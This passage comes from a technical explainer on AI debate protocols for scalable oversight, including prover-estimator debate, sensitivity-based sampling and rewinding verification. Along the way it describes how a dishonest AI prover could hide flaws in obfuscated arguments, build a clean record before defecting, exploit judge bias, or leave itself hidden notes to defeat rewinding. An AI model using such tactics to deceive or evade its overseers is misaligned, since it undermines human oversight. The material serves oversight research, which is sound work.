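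Adding debates wherever two runs disagree doesn't remove this limit. Two runs that use the same intervals will probably both report no factor in any of them, so no debate will start. If another run uses the fast test and finds that the number is not prime, that will reveal the conflict. But in a debate that follows Alice's intervals down the tree, Bob will still have to guess which interval contains a factor.

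### The cost of rejecting every suspect argument

A judge can protect soundness by refusing to accept any argument that a few hidden flaws could overturn, unless the opponent could have found those flaws. Alice's intervals would fail this test, but so would a correct physics argument with 60 delicate steps if the honest debater couldn't show that a mistake in it would be easy to find. Honest debaters can therefore lose with correct arguments, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* accepts this loss of completeness for the sake of safety.

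Barnes and Christiano expect the loss to be large. They think an expert can be justified in having 90% confidence in many more answers than the expert could defend with a written argument that a layperson can check step by step, because the expert relies on concepts and experience that have no short justification. In complexity theory terms, they had hoped that debate could solve problems in PSPACE, or even NEXP with cross-examination. They conclude that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, the judge can trust only answers to problems in MA, where a proof can be short enough for a fast, randomised program to check. Debaters could solve those problems by writing out their whole argument, which Barnes agreed would work when the argument is short enough.

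Obfuscated arguments would be less of a problem if judges could recognise them without finding the flaw. One possible sign is that the argument doesn't match the way the debater reached the answer, but this can also be true of honest debaters, who have to replace their intuitions with longer explanations that a judge can follow. Another option is a separate debate about whether the argument looks suspicious. Barnes thought this was the obvious next step, but doubted that the honest side could justify its suspicion. For example, an experienced physicist may only have a feeling that one approach will get messy and another will stay clean. Barnes said on AXRP that an argument about mechanics might look suspicious to a judge who knows that energy arguments are usually simpler, but in quantum physics Barnes would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

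### Barnes's two hopes

In a later online discussion, Barnes described two ways in which debate might still work. One is that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. They may be hard to construct for most claims, and Barnes thought the recipe above might fail under fairly weak assumptions about how debaters' knowledge is organised. The other is that debaters may usually be able to support what they know with a compact argument that survives a few small errors. The honest side in the physics debates may have used poor tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

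Translation is a counterexample to the idea that a compact argument usually exists. A model might learn to translate a language from untranslated text alone and have no short argument for why a sentence means what it does. But one reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suspected that a false translation would soon contradict itself. In the replies, one of the post's researchers said that weak forms of obfuscation are probably common. For example, a debater might offer the best answer found so far, knowing that more work might find a better one. An opponent with more computing time can often win such a debate. Factoring is unusual because a failed search reveals almost nothing about where the factor is.

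Barnes also hopes that a protocol could detect whether the debaters would find a flaw if there was one. People who understand the mathematics behind the primality test can quickly judge whether a proposed step in its proof is right, but they can't use that knowledge to work out which interval contains a factor. A protocol that could detect this difference would let the judge trust some long, delicate arguments. It still wouldn't help when a model has learned something it cannot explain in terms people understand.

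*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes one way to tell the difference. Bob picks two primes, multiplies them and gives the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. He asks the copy whether the product has a factor in a particular interval. If it says no when the answer is yes, Bob can reveal the factor and prove it wrong. If it admits it doesn't know, that suggests Alice couldn't have known the answers about her own intervals either.

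This test works only if Bob can make up a problem whose answer he knows and that Alice's copy can't tell apart from the real one. That is easy with products of primes, but for some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, finding even one solved example is too hard. A reader asked why "I don't know" should count against Alice, since she might know the answer to one problem and not to the other. The reply was that the protocol would need a proof that the two problems are similarly difficult, and that its designers did not know how to define similar difficulty in a useful way. Later protocols instead score probabilities for the sub-claims or choose which sub-claim to check by how much the answer depends on it.

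## Prover-estimator debate: scoring probabilities for sub-claims

In the dispute over RSA-2048, Bob lost because the rules made him pick an interval and he didn't know which one contained the factor. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras published prover-estimator debate, a protocol that doesn't require him to pick. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each one is to be true. Alice then has to say which of his estimates are wrong and whether each is too high or too low. She can't do that reliably if she doesn't know where the flaw in her own argument is.

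### One debate, step by step

Alice begins by answering a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes. The protocol draws an answer at random using that probability, and Alice earns a small opening reward if it matches hers. Each round then has five steps.

1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into q sub-claims.
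3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims jointly. He can say, for example, that exactly one of ten is false without saying which.
4. The protocol draws a set of true-or-false answers from Bob's probabilities, and the aggregator combines them into an answer for the current claim, 1 for true or 0 for false. If Alice said "too low", she earns the round's stake multiplied by this answer minus Bob's earlier estimate. If she said "too high", she earns the opposite amount, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing.
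5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim, and Bob's estimate for it carries over.

After d rounds, the judge rules on the last sub-claim directly. Alice again says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the judge's ruling replaces the random answer in the scoring. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for this ruling, so Alice can't tailor it to the dispute. Bob's total score is the negative of Alice's.

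The reward at stake grows by a fixed factor ρ each round, from 1/ρ^(d+1) in the opening round to 1 at the judge's ruling. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a short account of the protocol, calls ρ the reward ratio, but the formal version uses that name for 1/ρ.

Suppose Alice correctly claims that most of nine trials found that a drug works. Bob gives this a probability of 30%, and Alice says that is too low. If his estimates for the nine trials then imply a 90% chance that her claim is true, Alice earns 0.6 times the stake on average. Bob can avoid this by lowering his estimates until they imply 30%, but then some of them will be well below the truth, and Alice can continue the debate on one of those.

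A developer could get Bob's estimates from a language model by asking it the same question many times, or by reading the probability it assigns to each possible answer. In an amplified system, the subsystem whose answer is in doubt could act as the prover and another copy as the estimator.

### One hidden flaw among many

Alice again claims that RSA-2048 is prime and that none of ten intervals contains a factor. Bob has run the primality test, so he gives her answer a probability of zero, and she gets no opening reward. He then says that exactly one of the ten sub-claims is false, with each equally likely to be the false one, so each is 90% likely to be true. Every random draw therefore contains one false sub-claim, and the aggregator, a logical AND, returns 0. That matches Bob's earlier estimate, so Alice earns nothing.

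It matters that Bob can estimate the sub-claims jointly. If he had to treat them as independent, all ten would come out true in about 35% of draws. That would contradict his estimate of zero, and Alice would benefit.

Alice now picks an interval. Suppose the judge can rule on it immediately, and Alice says Bob's 90% is too low. Nine times in ten the interval contains no factor, and she earns 0.1. One time in ten it contains a factor, and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero, and it would also be zero if she said "too high".

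With q sub-claims, Bob gives each a 1/q chance of being false. If Alice splits one in the same way, he gives each new part a 1/q² chance. After three successive splits into ten parts, the chance is one in a thousand. In the recursive debate described earlier, Alice would win 999 of every 1,000 debates that reached this point. In prover-estimator debate, she earns 0.001 in each of those 999 and loses 0.999 in the other.

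The same scoring applies to less tidy arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who submits one enormous function that is probably full of bugs, though neither the programmer nor the reviewer knows where they are. The reviewer can express that suspicion by giving each part a probability, without having to find a bug.

### Why a good estimator exists

In real arguments, some sub-claims will usually be more likely than others to contain the flaw. Alice may have a hunch about which ones are weak, and she can exploit it if Bob's estimates ignore it. The proof of soundness shows that some version of Bob can account for everything Alice could exploit. His estimates only have to be close enough to the true probabilities that Alice can't tell the difference.

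The proof builds these estimates in steps. Bob starts by giving every combination of true and false sub-claims the same probability. The procedure then looks for a quick test, built from calls to Alice, whose average result on Bob's estimates differs from its result on the true answers by at least a small amount δ. If it finds one, it shifts Bob's estimates to reduce the difference and looks for another. This is online gradient descent, a standard optimisation method, and it runs out of such tests after a number of shifts proportional to 2^q/δ². After that, Alice gains less than 2δ per round on average from her judgements about where Bob is wrong.

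Nobody can actually run this procedure, because every step compares Bob's estimates with the true answers, and finding those could take exponential computation. It proves only that a good Bob exists and roughly how large he has to be. If η is the total that Alice may still earn from his mistakes, he needs on the order of

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

operations, each of which may consult Alice, where n is the length of the question. This is affordable only if q is small. Each additional sub-claim multiplies the main factor, 2^(3q), by eight, and with nine sub-claims it is already about 134 million.

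Training would have to find this Bob by trial and error. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained language models with the protocol, and the models converged on degenerate strategies instead.

### What an honest prover needs

To be useful, the protocol must reward an honest Alice more than a dishonest one. Soundness alone doesn't guarantee this, since a protocol that never rewarded anybody would also be sound. Proving that an honest Alice earns more requires two assumptions.

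One condition is provability, which requires a single strategy, within the prover's abilities, that correctly answers the original question, every sub-claim in the tree and the base questions at the bottom. The prover doesn't need a proof of any of these answers. Distillation aims to produce the same ability to answer all these questions.

The other is stability. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

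P(the combined answer is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

This has to hold for every ε and for any correlation between the errors. Suppose six of the nine drug trials found an effect. Reversing the majority means overturning at least two of those six. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that two or more are wrong is at most 3%, so ρ is 3. For a large literature in which two thirds of the studies support a claim, ρ is 4. If the claim requires all nine trials to have found an effect, one error reverses it, and ρ is 9. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* equates the smallest ρ that works with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which a later protocol uses to choose sub-claims.

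Stability prevents Bob from hiding a large lie in many small errors. Suppose ρ is 4, the debate has two splits, and Alice's answer is right. If Bob is honest throughout, Alice earns only the opening reward of 1/64. If he instead says that her answer is certainly wrong, he saves 1/64. At the first split, he can either give accurate estimates, which contradict what he just said, or stay consistent by being off by at least 1/4 on some sub-claim. Alice knows the true answers, so she finds that sub-claim and continues with it. At the second split he has the same choice, and to stay consistent he has to be off by at least 1/16 on some sub-claim.

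| Where Bob's lie ends | Remaining error | Stake | Bob's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First split | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Second split | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Judge's ruling | 1/16 | 1 | 1/16 |

Bob can divide his error by at most 4 in each round, while the stake grows by a factor of 4. He therefore loses at least 1/16, four times what he saved, no matter which round the lie ends in. He loses as much if he corrects himself gradually over several rounds.

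### The guarantees

The completeness bound follows from this argument. If the decomposition is provable on all but a share γ of questions, and stable on all but a share γ, then on at least 1 − 2γ of questions an honest Alice has an expected score of at least

1/ρ^(d+1).

This holds against any Bob, however much computing power he has. According to the soundness bound, for any strategy Alice adopts there is a Bob of the size given above who keeps her average score to at most

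s/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where s is the share of questions she answers correctly. An Alice who is right 80% of the time therefore earns at most 80% of what she could earn by always being right, plus the small allowance η.

Together the two bounds imply that training should end with a mostly truthful Alice. Suppose Bob's allowance η is ε/ρ^(d+1), where ε is now a small target error rate. An honest Alice could get an average score of at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1), while an Alice who is wrong on a share w of questions gets at most (1 − w + ε)/ρ^(d+1). If she can't improve her score by switching strategy, w is at most 3ε. The theorem allows up to another 2ε of error for training that stops slightly short of this point, so Alice correctly answers a share of more than 1 − 5ε of questions, or more than 95% when ε is 1%.

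This result describes a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob finds the best reply to it. In practice, a developer would update Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* counts the use of a Stackelberg equilibrium as a limitation, because earlier protocols achieved a stronger kind of equilibrium. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so it doesn't show that the judge can identify the honest side in any particular debate.

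The conditions are also demanding. The decomposition can fail to be provable on at most a share ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and it can fail to be stable on at most the same share. Alice may lose about as much as the whole final stake on such a question, while the reward for honesty is tiny. With ε at 1%, ρ at 4 and two splits, each kind of exception may affect at most one question in 6,400. With ten splits, the limit is about one in 420 million.

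Training also depends on how often a debate produces a useful signal. The number of debates needed is proportional to ρ^d, compared with q^d in ordinary recursive debate when Bob has to guess branches. With q = 9 sub-claims per split, ρ = 3 and d = 4 splits, that is 81 debates instead of 6,561, ignoring constant factors.

### Useful only if stable, but safe either way

The soundness bound doesn't assume stability. Alice's argument using intervals for RSA-2048 is very unstable, because one false sub-claim overturns the conclusion, but she still gained nothing from it.

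Suppose Alice is honest and has an equally fragile argument, a correct proof whose 1,000 steps are all necessary. Bob can say that her conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one step is wrong. His estimates are consistent, and he is off by only 0.001 on each step. Alice knows that every step is right, but she earns only 0.001 whichever one she picks. With one split and stakes that grow by 4, she should have earned 1/16. Her 0.001 is barely more than the zero that a prover earns by hiding a flaw in 1,000 steps.

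Raising ρ to 1,000 would restore the guarantee, but Alice's guaranteed score would be only one millionth of the final stake. The number of debates needed to detect a score that small would grow as fast as the number of steps to check. Without stability, the protocol therefore fails to reward some correct answers but still doesn't reward wrong ones. A developer can detect this failure during training because Alice's average score stays below 1/ρ^(d+1).

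### Stability from independent evidence

The first version of the protocol used a stricter condition, (ε, ρ)-stability. Under this condition, errors of less than ε in Bob's probability for each sub-claim, given the answers to the others, could change the probability of the main claim by at most ρ × ε. Because ρ was below 1, errors had to shrink on the way up the tree. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's illustration, somebody who is 90% sure of each sub-claim should be about 95% sure of the main claim. The rewards had to grow by a factor of at least 1/ε per round, or 20 if ε was 5%. The equilibrium result had the same form, with 1 − 4ε in place of 1 − 5ε.

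Few arguments are naturally this robust, but Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras showed how to build one when there is enough independent evidence. They adapted John von Neumann's method for making reliable machines out of unreliable parts. For each sub-claim, the argument takes a majority vote over several pieces of evidence.

Suppose a conclusion requires ten sub-claims to be true, and each piece of evidence has an independent 10% chance of being misleading. With one piece per sub-claim, at least one sub-claim will be wrong about 65% of the time. With a majority vote over five pieces, each sub-claim is wrong less than 1% of the time. The conclusion then fails about 8% of the time, which is less than the 10% error rate of a single piece of evidence.

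The amount of evidence needed multiplies with each level of the tree. With five votes per sub-claim and three levels, every base claim needs 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 independent pieces of evidence.

The votes also help only if the errors are independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note, considers the case where all the evidence comes from the same faulty source. If that source is wrong 10% of the time, all the votes fail together 10% of the time, however many there are. Someone who checks the pieces one by one will find the expected error rate of 10% and notice nothing unusual.

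Partial correlation also limits what voting can achieve. If the errors of n votes have an average correlation c, the votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. However large n becomes, this stays below 1/c. A correlation of 0.01 caps the value of the evidence at 100 independent votes. The average of 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues found between different model families would cap it at about four.

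The revised definition of stability allows any correlation between errors, so it gives no credit for independence. Ten sub-claims that must all be true have ρ = 10, which rises to about 17 with five votes for each. Bob can overturn the conclusion by saying that three of the five votes for one unnamed sub-claim are wrong together, and he is then only 6 percentage points off on each vote. Without the votes, he would have to be 10 points off on each sub-claim.

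An argument that relies on voting therefore needs some outside reason to believe that its evidence is independent. The judge's answers about whether each piece of evidence is correct don't reveal whether several pieces would fail together. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence could reliably tell if they are independent. The forum note suggests estimating the correlation from many past debates with the same prover and refusing to trust a vote when the correlation is too high. A prover could defeat this by behaving well until it had built up a clean record.

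Shared errors are a safety problem even though soundness doesn't depend on stability. The theorems compare Alice's answers with the answer the full tree would give if the judge ruled on every leaf. If all the judge's rulings rest on the same mistake, the full tree gives the wrong answer, and the protocol rewards Alice for agreeing with it.

A reader asked Irving about systematic bias, such as judges who rate any claim with a negative tone as improbable. Alice could choose sub-claims that trigger the bias, and Bob would lose points either for disagreeing with the judge or for contradicting himself. Irving replied that there are two questions. The first is whether the full computation, with people judging every branch, would be safe despite small errors, and the second is whether training by debate produces the same result as that computation. Systematic bias can make the full computation unsafe,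 so a correct debate protocol may not help.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes was impressed that the designers had formalised the obfuscated arguments problem well enough to prove theorems, but didn't think the result should much change anyone's view of how serious the problem is for methods that split questions recursively. Barnes also called the paper's title, which describes the method as avoiding obfuscation, "a bit misleading".

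Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, asked why, and whether Barnes doubted that proving a good Bob exists had any practical relevance. Barnes replied that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the original account of the problem, where the difficulty was telling honest arguments from obfuscated ones, not just rejecting both.

In the RSA-2048 example, Alice can no longer win under the new scoring by claiming that no interval contains a factor. But if Bob takes the prover's role and defends the primality test with a proof, his opponent can assign a little doubt to each step, and the honest argument then scores almost as low as the dishonest one.

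Another reader asked for an example of a claim with no stable argument. Barnes answered that the definition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step. That was true of the first definition, which required errors to shrink. The revised definition allows such proofs with ρ equal to the number of steps, but then the protocol offers no advantage over checking every step. Barnes also said that stability has to be weighed against compactness. A longer argument with more supporting evidence may be more stable, but it takes longer to explore, and the judge needs to learn quickly which debater is dishonest.

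Irving largely agreed, and added provability to the requirements. Without it, stability would be too easy to obtain. A mathematician can rewrite many problems as polynomials so that one mistake changes almost all the values. This creates plenty of apparent evidence, but an honest prover may have no feasible way to compute any of it. The designers also acknowledge that Alice may know the right answer to every sub-claim and still know only unstable ways to split the problem. In that case, the protocol can't reward her answer, even if both debaters know it is correct.

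They hope that important questions fall into two groups. Mathematical claims depend on every step, but debaters could prove them in Lean, a language in which a computer checks the proof. Scientific claims tend to rest on many noisy observations, which suits prover-estimator debate. Nobody has shown that most questions fit into one of these groups. To study questions between the two, Pfau proposed a debate about whether a textbook proof uses a certain theorem, in which the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present another valid proof, so the honest one would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and it isn't clear what independent evidence for that would look like.

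A reader, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving answered that the proof assumes Alice and Bob have the same knowledge and skills, like two copies of one model. In the formal version, Bob can use the same functions as Alice. In practice, a developer could let Bob read Alice's context or internal reasoning and keep the two models similar. If Alice is much stronger than Bob or very different from him, she may be able to use arguments he can't defend against. Subsystems in an amplified system are often copies of one model, so their knowledge and skills are easier to match than those of two unrelated models, but Bob will then also share Alice's mistakes.

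## Choosing which sub-claim to check by how much the answer depends on it

In prover-estimator debate, Alice decides which sub-claim to pursue. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Jiawei Li, Zhiyang Xun, Lijie Chen and Jonah Brown-Cohen, October 2026) proposes a protocol that gives this choice back to Bob, who doesn't need to know where the flaw is. Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with odds that depend on how much Alice's conclusion relies on each one. If the conclusion is so delicate that random picks would rarely expose a lie, Alice loses immediately.

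### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on an aggregator, a depth d and a limit on how sensitive an argument may be. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and then each round has four steps.

1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and commits to a yes or no for each. If the aggregator doesn't turn those answers into the one she has already given for the current claim, she loses.
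2. Bob computes how easily errors among her sub-answers could reverse the result. If the number is above the limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-claim at random, using odds from the same computation.
4. That sub-claim becomes the current claim, and Alice has to defend the answer she gave for it.

After d rounds, the judge answers the last sub-claim directly. Alice wins if her answer matches the judge's, and loses if it doesn't or if the aggregator rejects her way of splitting a claim. The aggregator may reject some correct splits because they are hard to verify, as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid ones.

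Li and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that carries out a social science project. Alice claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 qualify. If her claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Without reading any of them, Bob can draw one of the 66 at random, and his chance of picking one that doesn't qualify is at least 17 in 66, or about 26%. If Alice says that only 50 papers qualify, a mistake about one of them is enough to reverse the majority, and Bob's chance of drawing that paper may be only 1 in 50.

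### Fractional block sensitivity

The number that Bob computes is the fractional block sensitivity of Alice's split, or F. It equals the stability number ρ from prover-estimator debate.

A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims that would reverse the result if all their answers flipped together. In the example, any 17 of the 66 papers form one. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one sub-claim have a total weight of at most 1. F is the largest total weight that this allows:

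F = max Σ_B w_B, subject to Σ_(B containing i) w_B ≤ 1 for every sub-claim i.

If every weight had to be 0 or 1, this would be the number of sensitive blocks that fit without overlapping. Three blocks of 17 fit into 66 papers, with 15 papers left over. Fractional weights use the leftover papers too, which gives 66/17, or about 3.9.

This is a linear program, a problem of maximising or minimising a sum under linear constraints. Every linear program has a mirror image, called its dual, and here the dual has the same value. In the dual, Bob gives each sub-claim i a weight t_i of zero or more. Every sensitive block must have a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the overall total as small as possible:

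F = min Σ_i t_i, subject to Σ_(i in B) t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

He then draws sub-claim i with probability t_i/F. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 get zero.

| Aggregator | Alice's answers | Fewest errors that reverse the result | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99 | 99 yes | Any 50 | 1.98 |
| Majority of 99 | 66 yes, 33 no | Any 17 of the 66 | 3.9 |
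| Majority of 99 | 50 yes, 49 no | Any 1 of the 50 | 50 |
| AND of 99 | 99 yes | Any 1 | 99 |
| AND of 99 | 98 yes, 1 no | The single "no" | 1 |

F depends on both the aggregator and Alice's answers. An AND is as fragile as possible when she says that every sub-claim is true. When she says that exactly one is false, her conclusion depends only on that sub-claim, so Bob always chooses it to check.

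Bob can also check some sub-claims more often than others. Suppose a claim about a drug requires a clean safety review and a majority of nine positive trials, and Alice says that the review is clean and all nine trials are positive. The result reverses if she is wrong about the review or about five of the trials. The best weights are therefore 1 for the review and 1/5 for each trial, so F is 1 + 9/5 = 2.8. Bob draws the review about 36% of the time and each trial about 7% of the time. He has at least about a 36% chance of catching Alice whether she lies about the review or about five trials, while equal odds would catch a false review only 10% of the time.

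### Why random draws catch a lie

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong and her split has passed both checks. Her sub-answers produce the wrong answer, and the correct sub-answers would produce the right one. So she answered at least one sub-claim wrongly, and flipping exactly her wrong sub-answers would reverse the result. Those sub-claims form a sensitive block, so their weights add up to at least 1. The weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most the limit, F, so Bob draws one of the wrong sub-answers with probability at least 1/F.

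If he does, the next claim is also one that Alice has answered wrongly, and the same reasoning applies. The chance that the debate follows wrong answers all the way down is at least

(1/F) × (1/F) × … × (1/F) = F^(−d).

The judge then disagrees with Alice's last answer, and she loses. If she had failed an earlier check, she would only have lost sooner. Bob doesn't have to find the wrong answers or even know that there are any.

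An honest Alice always wins if she can split every claim within the limit and answer every sub-claim correctly. With 99 sub-claims per level and three levels, she has to give 297 sub-answers.

### What sampling saves

Suppose a tree has three levels and every split is like the 66 papers out of 99. One debate catches a wrong answer with probability at least about 1/59. An honest Alice never loses, so one loss is enough to reject an answer. Running about 174 debates catches a wrong answer 95% of the time. At two minutes a ruling, that takes a person just under six hours, while checking all 970,299 leaves would take more than 32,000 hours. The number of debates needed rises steeply with depth, and a tree with ten such levels would need over two million.

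If a claim is an AND of two sub-claims, and this structure repeats for ten levels, sampling is no better than checking one of the 1,024 leaves at random. F is 2, so one debate catches a lie with probability 1/1,024. The dispute over whether exactly 700 expense claims are allowable has this form, because Alice's counts for both halves have to be right. Bob would do much better on that question by counting each half and choosing one that Alice got wrong.

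Sampling works much better when the question is whether at least 600 claims are allowable. If Alice falsely says yes and lists 700, at least 101 of them aren't allowable. A person can check 20 random claims from her list in 40 minutes, and will find at least one that isn't allowable more than 95% of the time.

This check can work even when the subsystems agree. If every copy of a model misreads the minibar rule and wrongly allows 101 claims, Bob may still draw some of those receipts, and the person who reads them can notice the mistake.

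### The lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. They combine Bob and the judge into one checker, who sees the whole tree, can exchange any messages with Alice, and can ask for m human judgements. Suppose every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least F. Whatever the checker's method, there is an alternative set of human judgements that reverses the correct answer at the root but changes the checker's chance of saying yes by at most m/F^d. To be right with probability at least 1 − ε in both cases, the checker needs

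m ≥ (1 − 2ε) × F^d.

In the three-level example, 95% reliability requires at least 53 human judgements. The sampling protocol uses 174, about three times the minimum.

The proof works by changing human judgements that the checker rarely asks about. However the checker divides its questions among the sub-claims, some sensitive block gets at most 1/F of them. The same is true inside each sub-claim of that block, and so on down the tree, so after d levels there is a set of leaves that together get at most F^(−d) of the questions. Changing the human judgements on only those leaves would change the answer at the root, and the checker could detect the change only by asking about one of them.

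The bound assumes that every leaf asks a different question, since otherwise one ruling could settle many leaves. It also treats human judgement as a black box that the checker can consult but not inspect. Classical interactive proofs get much stronger results by examining the program that produces the answers. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for people because it would require something like reading the code of human judgement, but they hope a weaker assumption might help.

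In *Debate is efficient with your time*, the judge could settle a debate over a tree of this size by reading a few dozen bits. This is consistent with the lower bound, because the bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, while the paper lets Bob do unlimited work to find the error before the judge reads anything. Doubly-efficient debate could also reduce the judge's questions to one here, but the debaters' work would grow in proportion to the number of leaves.

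### Compared with prover-estimator debate

The two protocols cover the same problems and share a definition of stability. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Li, Xun and Chen found an error in its original main theorem and fixed it by replacing the first definition of stability with this one.

Prover-estimator debate's guarantee holds only on average over questions, but the sampling protocol guarantees an F^(−d) chance of catching a lie on every question. A developer who cares about one answer can therefore repeat the sampling protocol on it until the chance of missing a lie is small enough.

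The sampling protocol also makes training simpler, because Bob doesn't have to keep adapting to Alice. Alice wins by being honest whatever Bob does, and Bob gets his guarantee against any Alice by following one fixed rule. Li and colleagues call these dominant strategies and expect them to be easier to train. Calling Bob's rule dominant is a slight overstatement, since if he knew which paper was unsound, he would do better to choose it than to draw at random. A developer could let Bob choose freely in half of the debates and have him draw at random in the rest, which would use what he knows and still keep at least half of the guaranteed chance.

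Bob's rule can be simple enough for an ordinary program to follow. For a majority of 99 papers, computing the odds takes one line of arithmetic, while the estimator in the earlier proof would need a number of operations proportional to 2^297. More complicated aggregators could be harder to handle, because the linear program has a constraint for every sensitive block and there may be up to 2^q − 1 such blocks.

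The main disadvantage is the strict limit. An honest prover with a delicate argument earns very little in prover-estimator debate, but here she loses. When the limit is 4, Alice's false claim that RSA-2048 has no factor in any of ten intervals fails, but so does a correct proof with ten essential steps. Alice could stay within the limit by splitting the range into two intervals at each level, but she would then need about 1,024 levels to reach a single number, and the rules fix the depth in advance.

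Raising the limit allows more arguments but requires more debates. With a limit of 10 and three levels, reaching 95% takes nearly 3,000 debates instead of 174. Li and colleagues argue that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on every one of many fuzzy judgements. That makes sense for a literature review, but less so for an aircraft inspection, where one cracked part is reason enough not to fly.

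### One model without an opponent

If Bob mostly draws at random, a second AI system may not be necessary. Chen and colleagues do without one when a computation is ε-robust, where ε is the fraction of human judgements that can be wrong without changing the result. Their protocol that uses the fewest resources for such computations has four steps.

1. The model runs the whole computation and records every question for a person, along with the answer it expects.
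2. It sends the verifier a hash of this record, so it can't change the record later.
3. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the record matches the hash and leads to the claimed result.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random. The model reveals them, and the verifier puts the same questions to a person.

If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. The chance that the random picks miss every wrong answer is at most 1/e², or about 14%, and repeating the protocol reduces it further.

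An ε-robust computation has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, according to Li and colleagues, but F can be much smaller because Bob's odds don't have to be equal. In the three-level tree of papers, reversing the answer takes 17³, or 4,913, wrong leaves, about 0.5% of the leaves. Sampling leaves with equal odds would take 591 checks to reach 95%, compared with 174 for Bob's method. The single model also has to answer all 970,299 leaf questions, while Alice gives 297 sub-answers per debate.

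The single-model protocol also needs a complete description of the computation in advance, whereas Alice can invent her tree as she goes. This matters for amplification, where each subquestion may depend on the last answer and nobody writes out the full procedure beforehand. Chen and colleagues say that handling tasks the verifier can't describe is an open problem.

Another protocol needs only one question when a low-degree polynomial gives all the answers. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so comparing them at one random point will almost certainly expose a false record. A database can be converted into this form. Human judgement is much less likely to suit the protocol, because most of the random points don't correspond to any question a person could read.

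### Rewinding the model

Both of these protocols rely on cryptography that is secure only under unproven assumptions and against models with limited computing power. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI is now casting doubt on such assumptions. It cites recent AI-discovered refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. It also cites a result that, if these refutations are correct, gives a faster algorithm for the problem that protects elliptic-curve encryption.

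Their own method relies on the developer's control of the computer that runs the model, rather than on cryptography. The verifier saves the model's state just after the model settles on its record, and restores that state before each question. The model can't adjust an answer to fit the other questions because it has no memory of them. Cross-examination uses the same idea. The method fails if the model can leave notes for itself in storage that the verifier doesn't also restore.

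Guan and colleagues measured the computation required on handwritten digits, using a classifier like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. Their program ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. The verifier ran the classifier a median of about 76 times, even as the number of votes rose from 256 to about 67 million, with less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of accepting a false result. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth of the time needed to run the vote directly, but the prover took about 60 times as long.

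By their formula, 76 questions are enough only if the result of the vote would stay the same with about 31% of the answers wrong. For the majority of 66 papers out of 99, that limit is about 16%. No person or language model took part, so the test measured how many questions the checks require, not whether real oversight tasks are this robust.

The construction in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) is meant to add privacy, so that a verifier can check a result without learning the confidential information behind it.

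### When the checker makes mistakes

All of these protocols define a correct answer by human judgement. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for a person who makes mistakes while checking a single model. In their example, a conference organiser checks whether a schedule meets J requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the schedule violates a requirement, one random check finds the violation with probability at least 1/J. The organiser accepts the schedule after enough checks pass and rejects it as soon as one fails.

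Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim, whatever the model does. But each additional check gives a true claim another chance to fail and leaves the person less effort for each one. Splitting the work can still help if the smaller checks are easy enough. With assumed figures for mental effort, five small random checks on a multiplication of two matrices meet the targets for both kinds of error, while redoing the multiplication with the same total effort does not.

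The sampling protocol is vulnerable to such mistakes because a single loss is enough to reject an answer. If the judge gets 1% of rulings wrong, independently each time, an honest Alice will win all 174 debates only about 17% of the time. Allowing a few losses would protect her, but it would also protect a liar. On average, the honest Alice would lose between one and two of the 174 debates, and a liar who hides her errors as well as possible would lose between four and five, so the judge would need many more debates to tell them apart reliably.

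## How far the judge can be trusted

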